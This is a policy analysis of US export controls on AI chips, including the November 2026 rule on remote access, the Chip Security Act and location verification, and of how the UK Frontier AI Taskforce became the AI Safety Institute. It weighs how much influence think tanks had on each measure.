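Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a licence exception for smaller buyers, covering up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient each year, or about 1,700 H100s. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the rule also controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. This extended the threshold from Biden's 2023 order to export law.

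Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It remained in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally removed the country groups, the control on model weights and most of the exceptions.

### Renting chips outside China

The 2022 controls restricted the sale of chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent them in Malaysia. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not state whether that included renting. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power fell outside export law, because the provider ships nothing to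 the customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centres built to serve Chinese customers.

Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The House passed it by a large majority in mid-January 2026, as Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. BIS supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate cloud services. By mid-November the bill had not become law.

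BIS had meanwhile begun to use customer checks more narrowly. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published three days after the House vote (Federal Register, 2026), made "rigorous" KYC procedures a condition of certain licences, to stop buyers from giving unauthorised parties remote access. In June, BIS confirmed that companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries needed licences for advanced chips anywhere in the world. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) notes that this guidance did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

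### The November 2026 rule

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the seller knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly described the restriction as covering data centres in the embargoed countries.

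The H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

and the rule's limit works out at

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

or 95 servers with eight chips each. With Nvidia's newer B200, which the National Law Review puts at 36,000 TPP, 334 chips exceed the limit. It applies to all the restricted customers of a data centre together, so two Chinese companies renting 400 H100s each would exceed it. Sites that share workloads "as a unified whole" count as one.

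This limit is far lower than the one in Biden's order. Running nonstop at full speed, 758 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The 2023 order was meant to identify the few customers able to train a frontier model, but the 2026 rule also covers Chinese companies that rent enough chips for much smaller projects.

To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, a chip seller must obtain evidence of the data centre's own know-your-customer checks, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries own or control any of the centre's customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot supply this evidence, BIS will presume that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A data centre that starts serving restricted companies after receiving its chips also needs a licence, even if somebody else imported them.

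Data centres that already provide this much computing power to restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement. A separate part of the rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, but exempts American-owned recipients if the supplier files monthly reports.

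BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited some of this business. It now interprets "for an entity" to include supplying chips to a data centre where a restricted company uses more than half the computing power, and it wants companies that have done so to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions "significant but contestable". WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule without the Remote Access Security Act. BIS's earlier support for the bill strengthens that objection. The new restriction on sending chips to a data centre looks less vulnerable to it, because it still regulates the movement of goods.

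### Who shaped the 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule's preamble also names them as the drafters, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the administration was split over whether to issue the rule. A think tank's contacts with those two bodies would therefore be much stronger evidence of influence than its contacts with BIS.

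BIS's announcement mentions no outside research. AI governance researchers had proposed checks on cloud customers before BIS did, and Saif Khan's 2021 paper for CSET had included cloud computing among its options for export controls. Publishing first is necessary for influence but doesn't prove it, and the rule's content suggests other sources. BIS already used TPP, the headquarters test and KYC guidance for exporters. The Treasury oversees KYC in American banks, so its officials would have known without a think tank's help why a customer's owners matter. Egan and Heim had proposed reports on high-risk developers, not a licence that depends on the customer's nationality.

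A scandal at Nvidia may have hastened the rule's release, but it cannot have prompted the work on it. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the release, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* presents the rule as following from that episode. However, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had already reported in the summer that a small group inside the administration was working on the rule.

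Research probably had little direct effect on the 2026 rule, though it may have helped make remote access a familiar problem in Congress and the White House. The checks that Egan and Heim wanted American cloud providers to make are still not in force. The new rule does not cover data centres in the United States. A Chinese company needs a licence to rent 758 H100s in Malaysia, but the rule would not stop it from renting them in Virginia without one.

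## Location checks on AI chips and the Chip Security Act

Rules on who may buy or rent American AI chips work only if the chips stay where the exporter said they would go. Smugglers have moved some to China through third countries. In December 2024, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* warned that neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials could reliably tell where exported chips ended up. By then, researchers at several think tanks had suggested using the chips themselves to help verify their location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location verification a condition of export. Congressional leaders cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence bill in December 2026, but redrafting had already made the signal from the chip optional.

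### Controls built into the chip

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are security features in a chip, or attached to it, that help enforce rules about its use. In January 2024, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed an ambitious version. The report was a joint project with another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). It called for every data-centre AI chip to contain a hardened security module. The module would check that the chip was running genuine, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required it, that it held a valid operating licence. The licence would be a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically, so a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence was not renewed.

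The module could also help users prove what they had done with a chip, such as how much computation a training run took, without handing over their data. CNAS thought developers could use this to report credibly on training runs above a compute threshold.

The report argued that sweeping export controls cost American companies sales and are hard to enforce, whereas mechanisms built into the chips might let the government restrict only dangerous users. Much of the technology was already in use in iPhones, which block unauthorised apps, and in Google's data centres, where the company checks remotely that nobody has compromised its chips. But manufacturers had not designed these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. The report estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to make them that secure. It recommended a government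 working group led by NIST, and easier export terms for companies that built in the security features.

RAND published a working paper on the same subject that month. It described a licence that a chip would need to keep running, and a limit on which other chips it could connect to, to stop buyers from combining small purchases into a large cluster. As in the CNAS report, companies that added such features might get looser export controls in return.

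IAPS's later paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by Asher Brass and Aarne, made a much more modest proposal, which was to check only a chip's location. It suggested that chipmakers could probably add this check to existing chips with a firmware update. This is the proposal closest to the Chip Security Act.

The government was interested in the general idea before these papers came out. The Commerce Department asked for public comments on such mechanisms in October 2023, when it revised the chip controls, and CNAS cites the request as a sign of official interest.

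### How a delay-based check works

IAPS favoured a method based on a signal's travel time. A server in a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. The signature proves which chip answered, and the server measures how long the answer took.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways, so:

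maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If the answer arrives after 5 milliseconds, then

200 × 5 / 2 = 500 km

and the chip must be within about 500 km of the server. It is probably a good deal closer, because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays of its own. Servers in other cities can narrow the area further.

The method's main strength, as Dorsey (2026) points out in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, is that an attacker can add delay but cannot remove it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen could not answer a server in Singapore in less than 26 milliseconds. Adding delay would only enlarge the area where the chip might be, which would look suspicious. Dorsey adds that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 and that it can identify the country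 a chip is in.

Whether a location check can rule out China depends on the country. Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could show that a chip was outside China only if the chip answered within 1.5 milliseconds. A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could also put the key in a device next to the server, and the device would answer promptly while the chip ran in China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against this sort of tampering, possibly by governments, among the problems that need more research.

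A less skilled smuggler could disconnect the chip. The server would detect that the chip had stopped responding but not where it had gone, and the chip would keep working unless it required a licence to operate. A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents computing power in Malaysia, the chips there pass the check without any deception.

### The bills of May 2025

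Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced S.1705, the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on 8 May 2025. The bill would have given Commerce 180 days to require that every export-controlled AI chip have mechanisms to verify its location. Exporters would have had to tell BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House a week later. The official record of H.R.3447 lists seven other original sponsors from both parties, including Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat.

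The bill also gave Commerce a year to work with the Defense Department on a study of stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require any it thought appropriate. According to a summary from Sen. Tom Cotton's office, the longer schedule allowed for the years companies need to develop a new generation of chips.

The think tanks had made similar suggestions. CNAS had recommended starting with firmware updates and then hardening the hardware of later chips. The bill directed Commerce to study, among other things, "workload verification" and ways of changing how an illicitly acquired chip functions, which correspond to the two main elements of the CNAS design. It also called for recommendations on relaxing export controls for chips with good security, much as CNAS and RAND had proposed.

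These matches are fairly specific, and few congressional staff would have come up with the phrase "workload verification" unaided, so somebody who knew this research probably helped with the first draft. But no public record shows who that was, and the specialists in this field are a small group who read each other's papers, so the matches are not enough to distinguish CNAS's influence from RAND's or IAPS's.

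### How the bill became looser

Huizenga's side had rewritten the bill by 15 July 2025. The *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text, doubled the main deadline to a year. It also changed what counted as a chip security mechanism. A company could comply through:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic certifications by an American company, or its subsidiary, that it still securely controlled all the chips
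- "ping-based" checks, in which a chip answers a trusted "landmark" server
- another method that Commerce judged good enough

The IAPS paper also calls the servers that time a chip's answers "landmarks". Engineers who work on locating computers on the internet have long used the same term, so sharing it is only weak evidence that someone borrowed from the paper.

The July draft stated that nothing in the Act should be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch, a limit on where a chip can operate, or location hardware on the chip. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. The July wording is weaker, because it doesn't forbid Commerce to require a kill switch under some other power. It was still a clear political retreat from the operating licences CNAS had recommended.

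By 29 August 2025 Huizenga had drafted a similar text as an amendment to that year's defence bill. It required only a mechanism that "permits" location verification. It also dropped workload verification and methods of altering smuggled chips from the list of things to study, so the parts of the bill that most resembled CNAS's work were gone within four months. The drafting lawyers had left queries in the text, including "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" Congress did not enact the measure that year.

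The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version of the bill in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post, quotes that version's main clauses at length and compares them with the original. Rehman says she has no legal experience.

| | Bills of May 2025 | Drafts of July and August 2025 | Committee version of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Mechanisms that carry out location verification | Audits, certifications or pings can all count | A mechanism that can show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination; audits can still count |
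| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| When exporters must report | When they obtain credible information of diversion or tampering | The same | Also when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Power to require them | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | The same | Commerce may require them |

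In the worst case, stronger mechanisms would arrive four years after the Act became law, compared with three under the May 2025 bills. Rehman also objects that a "periodic" audit need not be a surprise. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice because operators who know the date can remove whatever they want to hide. Even if an audit is honest, a chip that disappears the day after may not be missed until the next one, whereas a server could detect its absence within hours.

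Accepting audits was partly a concession to industry, but there were also practical reasons for it. Some customers keep their chips on networks with no outside connection, so those chips cannot respond to a ping. Certification by an American company also makes some sense when the company itself runs the data centre abroad, because smugglers would have to get the chips past its staff.

The reporting duty in the committee's March version was stricter than in the original bill. Under the May 2025 text, an exporter that received no information about a chip did not have to report anything. Under the committee's text, a chip's failure to respond could trigger a report, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. But Huizenga's next revision, which U.S. Congress (2026) dates to 28 June, said only that Commerce's rule "may include" such a requirement.

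Rehman assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association lengthened the deadlines. The association's public objection in March 2026 came too late to have done so, because the one-year deadline was already in the July 2025 draft, but earlier lobbying could have. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga himself says the bill benefited from industry feedback and the administration's technical assistance. That's good evidence that both industry and the administration affected the text, although he doesn't say who asked for what.

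Reports of the committee's vote on 26 March conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says members approved the bill by voice vote, while the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga announced a unanimous 42–0 vote. The committee's press release gives no count. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page reproduces the official action line, "Yeas and Nays: 42 - 0", so a recorded vote almost certainly took place. Committees often take a voice vote first and a recorded vote later the same day, which may explain the discrepancy.

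### Supporters, objections and Nvidia's private view

Groups that seldom work together supported the bill. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, campaigned for it. So did FDD Action, whose *Action Alert* (2026), issued the day before the markup, urged committee members to vote for it. Dorsey made the conservative case at Heritage. The CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* mainly argues that without location checks, BIS must choose between broad restrictions that push customers towards Chinese chips and generous exports that smugglers exploit. The group presents the choice of audits or pings as an advantage and stresses that companies, not the government, would do the checking.

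Some companies also backed the bill and expected it to bring faster export approvals and larger deals, according to a June 2026 article, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also wrote that the technology needed to be validated on a global scale before Congress required it. The CAIS Action Fund replied that nobody could test the technology on that scale without deploying it. It also quoted Nvidia as saying that software-based verification was "technically feasible to develop".

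Both sides had a point, because they were discussing different standards. Timing a signal from an H100 is clearly possible. Making the result trustworthy when a rich smuggler owns the chip is much harder. CNAS wanted such mechanisms but warned in 2024 that existing security features were not ready for that. The objection is much weaker against the later versions of the bill, since a company that found pings infeasible could send an auditor.

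Foster said that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing but responded in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster's word alone would be modest evidence, because he is a sponsor of the bill and was speaking in November 2026, when Nvidia was politically weak.

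Nvidia's own behaviour makes large-scale chip tracking more believable. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia said that it would require some specialist cloud providers outside the United States to use the software for Commerce Department audits, and that it would visit customers' sites after delivery. The software already covered more than 100,000 processors, which answers the claim that nobody could track chips at scale. But a tool that works with cooperative customers may not catch a determined smuggler, and Nvidia had declined to tell Reuters whether it could prevent smuggling.

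### What else moved the bill

Smuggling would probably have led Congress to act even if no think tank had written about chips. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled to China in 2024. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still saying in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of smuggling.

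The House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party claims some of the credit for the bill. Its press release, described in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, presented the bill as a response to concerns raised in the committee's report on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The claim is plausible, since the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, was one of the original House sponsors. The report helps explain why Congress wanted a bill against smuggling, but not why the bill's remedy was location verification.

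Federal prosecutions kept the subject in the news. In November 2025 prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals with sending chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 they charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Super Micro, with conspiring to divert chips worth $2.5 billion. Both cases came after the bill was introduced in May 2025, so neither can have inspired it. But the Super Micro indictment may have helped the bill through the House committee, which had taken no action on it for ten months and approved it a week after the indictment. Bloomberg Government writes that the case gave the bill new urgency.

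Foster is a more plausible alternative to the think tanks as the source of the idea. He designed chips during his career as a particle physicist, and in S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) he explains how cryptographic challenges could confirm a chip's location. Before the House bill appeared, he told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. He wanted one set of rules to track chips and another to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Two sources told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracked its own AI chips in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

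Foster could therefore have worked out the scheme himself or learned of it from industry. But his proposal to track chips and require a licence for them to start up is very close to what the think tanks had published the year before, and a legislator with his background is likely to read their papers. Both explanations could be partly true. The researchers probably made the idea detailed and respectable enough to put in a bill, and Foster was unusually well equipped to judge that it would work. Without the think tanks' work, Congress might well have approved more money for BIS inspectors or harsher penalties instead.

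### Into the defence bill

The scandal that led to Huang's brief resignation in November 2026 came too late to explain why the bill was included in the defence package. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news item dated 15 July, reported that the Senate's managers would add the Chip Security Act to their version of the National Defense Authorization Act. They would also add the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three bills.

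The scandal did make the bills harder to remove. During the previous year's negotiations, Nvidia and the White House had stripped out another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. By late November 2026, Nvidia was in no position to do this again. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that sponsors from both parties cited the scandal in their appeals, and that Hakeem Jeffries, whose Democrats had just won the House, promised to work to keep the chip provisions. The administration was offering comments on some of the measures but had not endorsed them.

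On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed the day before to include all three bills in the defence bill. People familiar with the talks said that his was the last approval needed and that the three bills had changed very little. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, and the White House could still ask for changes, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

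Eastland describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. If that wording reflects the final text, Commerce will decide how much location verification takes place, because it could accept inventory checks for most exporters or require location signals wherever smuggling is likely. Foster has said he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify that licence before it could connect. This would restore the part of the 2024 proposals that Congress had dropped.

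## The creation of the UK Frontier AI Taskforce

In March 2023 the British government announced a taskforce to help Britain build and use foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. By November ministers had turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which tests companies' models for danger. Between those dates, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former Labour prime minister, helped produce a report proposing a national laboratory to do much the same thing. Because the report came after the taskforce was announced, it deserves only a fairly small share of the credit for the AI Safety Institute.

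### What the dates rule out

| 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague publish their first joint report on science and technology |
| March | The government announces the taskforce in a review of foreign and security policy |
| April | The AI Council, a committee advising ministers, publishes a paper on foundation models |
| 24 April | The taskforce gets £100 million |
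| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes a statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| 13 June | Blair and Hague publish a second report, on AI |
| 18 June | The investor Ian Hogarth becomes the taskforce's chair |
| 7 September | It becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 2 November | It becomes the AI Safety Institute |

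*A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), published in June, cannot have caused the government to create the taskforce, because the government had already set it up, a decision the report endorsed. The report also recommended that the taskforce's head report directly to the prime minister. But the UK government's April press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, had already announced that the taskforce would report to the prime minister and the technology secretary, so the similarity is not evidence of influence.

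The February report came early enough to have influenced the taskforce's creation. Macon-Cooney and colleagues recall that it urged the state to use data and technology to make public services cheaper and better, and they call the taskforce a first step towards that. This claim is fairly modest, and the government's April plans fit it.

The AI Council has a better claim to the original idea. In December 2022, soon after the release of ChatGPT, it sent ministers a memo recommending that Britain build national capability in large language models. The memo did not specify what form this should take and suggested consulting industry and academia first. The April press release used similar language, promising to build "'sovereign' national capabilities". Such phrases are common in British policy, so the similarity is only weak evidence, but the memo's subject and timing also fit. By the time the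 council had expanded the memo into *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), the taskforce existed, and the council could only offer to help refine its scope.

### From building models to testing them

In April the government planned to spend the £100 million on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Safety was already one of the plan's aims. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called the safety and reliability of AI systems the greatest capability Britain could develop. But most of the announcement concerned growth, health care and education.

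In its first progress report that September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described the much narrower mission of building a research team that could evaluate risk "at the frontier of AI". The report contains nothing about pilots in public services. Its examples of the risks include models that write software well enough to increase the threat of cyberattacks.

The change was under way by the Downing Street meeting of 24 May. Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* reports that the three chief executives agreed to work closely with the taskforce, which would develop approaches to AI safety. Sunak also publicly acknowledged for the first time that AI might pose an "existential" threat. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak persuaded each of the chief executives to let the government test new models before release. This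 was all nearly three weeks before the second Blair–Hague report came out. The report could have started the change only if its advice had reached officials privately beforehand, and no public evidence shows that it did.

TIME's account of the 24 May meeting is hard to reconcile with the date of the extinction statement. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that Sunak asked the chief executives why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but the statement came out six days later. Sunak may have heard about it in advance, since the organisers had to collect signatures first, or TIME's sources may have confused two conversations. Unless he knew about it beforehand, the statement cannot explain what he did on 24 May. It probably had more influence on the international AI safety summit that he announced in June. ITPro Today's *World Leaders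 Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at that point as "in a state of panic".

Cost probably also contributed to the change, though no official seems to have said so publicly. Macon-Cooney and colleagues calculated that, under existing plans, the entire British state would have enough computing power in 2026 to train about one model on the scale of GPT-4, four years after OpenAI trained GPT-4 itself. They also noted that the taskforce's £100 million was less than a tenth of Google DeepMind's annual budget. That was too little for Britain to compete with the leading companies at building models, but testing models is far cheaper if the companies provide access.

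Officials gave their own reasons a week after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Emran Mian, the civil servant in charge of digital technologies, told MPs that companies had a commercial incentive to rush products to market and should not be "marking their own homework". He added that there was a strong case for public funding because the science of evaluation was so new. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, argued that companies lacked the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst biological and cyber threats. He also doubted that OpenAI would spend six months testing another model, as it had with GPT-4, now that it had serious competitors.

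### Sentinel and the other June proposals

Macon-Cooney and colleagues proposed a laboratory with the placeholder name Sentinel. It would develop ways to test and control advanced AI, advise Britain and its allies on how fast AI was progressing, and fund alternatives to large language models. Companies could pledge to hand over the code and other details of their models, or international law might eventually require it. Within five years, Sentinel would become the "brain" of an international regulator. Macon-Cooney and colleagues thought it would probably fail unless it had enough money to work at the cutting edge and was free of normal civil service constraints.

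| Proposal in June 2023 | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Sentinel, a laboratory attached to a regulator | Set up the AI Safety Institute, which tests models but does not regulate |
| Shield the taskforce from Treasury processes | Applied the same controls as to other departmental spending |
| 30,000 AI chips for researchers, and an exascale supercomputer within a year | Bought about 6,500 chips in two new machines; missed the exascale deadline |
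| Reports on training runs above a compute threshold | Created no such duty |
| Checks by cloud providers on their largest AI customers | Created no such duty |
| Dissolve the AI Council | Dissolved it by September |
| Wind down the Alan Turing Institute's work on AI | Named the Turing Institute as a partner |

Of the large proposals, Sentinel came closest to being adopted. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes a permanent body that would test new models before and after release and inform policy in Britain and abroad, with the United States and Singapore as its first partners. In an April paper, two months before the June report, the AI Council had asked for a similar "proving ground" to assess what foundation models could do, and where they failed, before anyone deployed them. Sunak's deal on access was also in place, so officials could have thought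 of a testing body without the report, but it may have encouraged them to make the body permanent and international.

The institute fell well short of Sentinel in money and power. Mian told MPs it had £100 million for two financial years and that funding would continue at that level until the end of the decade. That is about £50 million a year, whereas the report put DeepMind's annual budget before its merger with Google at about £1 billion.

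The government also tried to get the companies' model weights, which would have allowed much deeper examination. TIME reports that the companies considered this a "complete nonstarter", because other governments would then ask for the same. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests and that the testers would not enter classified information. When MPs asked Clifford about access that November, he did not mention the earlier request, and said the government was not requesting weights "at this stage" because the tests did not need them.

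The government announced a thirtyfold increase in computing capacity, but this was still far less than the 30,000 chips the report called for. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 advanced chips and Dawn in Cambridge has about 1,000, together little more than a fifth of that number.

The dissolution of the AI Council is the most specific match with the June report. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), from a House of Lords hearing on 12 September, the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence referred to his time on the council "when it existed". The government had therefore acted within three months of the recommendation. But ministers also had a new taskforce with its own advisory board, which made the council easy to drop. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the government had also disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics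 and Innovation. The June report may have given ministers a respectable argument for dissolving a council they already wanted to drop.

### Advisers, researchers and company heads

Clifford had the best opportunity to shape the taskforce while its purpose was changing. He was an investor who chaired ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. From April, he advised Sunak and the technology secretary on the taskforce's development while the government looked for someone to chair it, and he later became vice-chair of its advisory board. No published document shows what he recommended in his first two months, so the evidence for his influence is his position and the timing.

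Nitarshan Rajkumar paused his doctorate to join the technology department in April, after the government had announced the taskforce, so he can't have prompted its creation. When Hogarth arrived in June, Rajkumar was the department's only researcher with experience of frontier AI. Hogarth wrote in the September progress report that Rajkumar had "materially influenced many of the bold efforts" Britain was making on AI safety. Hogarth was well placed to know, but he was praising a colleague and named no decision that Rajkumar changed.

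The turn towards safety began before Hogarth arrived, and was probably why the government chose him. That April he had published an essay in the Financial Times urging companies to slow the race to what he called "God-like AI". *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* put "vital AI safety research" at the top of the taskforce's work. Hogarth's own contribution was getting that work started quickly. Within 11 weeks he had recruited researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI, and had brought in the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as an adviser. The taskforce needed that team to make much use of the access that companies had promised.

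The heads of the three companies provided the access to their models, and their warnings probably influenced Sunak more than any think tank's did. In a speech on 12 June he cited "the very pioneers of AI". The companies also limited the scheme by refusing to hand over their model weights. A rule requiring companies to submit their models would have given them less say, but the government had no law that allowed it to impose one.

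Two British think tanks, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI, influenced the June report more clearly than they influenced the government. They had criticised an official review of computing for paying too little attention to how people would use the new capacity. Macon-Cooney and colleagues cite this criticism and credit the Centre for Long-Term Resilience with the idea that researchers who want more computing power should have to show that they will use it responsibly. Their proposed checks on cloud customers come from both think tanks, a Cambridge research centre and OpenAI. This is unusually good evidence of influence because they name and quote their sources, but the British government did not adopt the ideas as legal duties. The Centre for the Governance of AI also had a route into government through Jade Leung, who worked there before joining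 OpenAI and became the institute's chief technology officer.

The taskforce would very probably have turned to testing in 2023 even without the second Blair–Hague report. Sunak's interest in the subject and the companies' willingness to cooperate may have been necessary for that shift.

### The charge that a narrow network took over

Critics in Britain, as in Washington, objected to the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its supporters consider AI one of the most likely causes of human extinction, and Open Philanthropy has funded much of the research on that risk. spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) claimed that the "weirdos have captured Westminster" and argued that such groups would have remained obscure without billionaires' money.

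The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, offered more evidence in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) and in Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. Paul Christiano, a member of the advisory board, had worked for OpenAI and was advising Open Philanthropy when it made its 2017 grant to the company. Byline Times reported that David Krueger, who helped plan the taskforce's research, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist organisations. The founders of DeepMind had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First. Byline Times also pointed readers to a Politico story about the effect of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's agenda.

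Most of these ties don't explain the change of purpose. The government announced Christiano's and Krueger's roles in September, more than three months after the Downing Street meeting. The two could have affected which tests the taskforce ran, but there is no sign that they were involved in the decision to run tests. Clifford was there when the purpose changed, but his link is to DeepMind's founders, which suggests commercial influence and has little to do with effective altruism.

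Lawrence made a version of the commercial criticism to the Lords committee, on the same panel as Hogarth. He said that large technology companies wanted to keep their systems closed to avoid disruption, and that there was "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". Lawrence had led the AI Council's work on foundation models, so he may have resented its abolition. But he had a point about who was giving the advice, because the council's paper had discussed bias, job losses and monopoly alongside security, and the government then dissolved the council and relied on a smaller circle. By October Sunak was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*).

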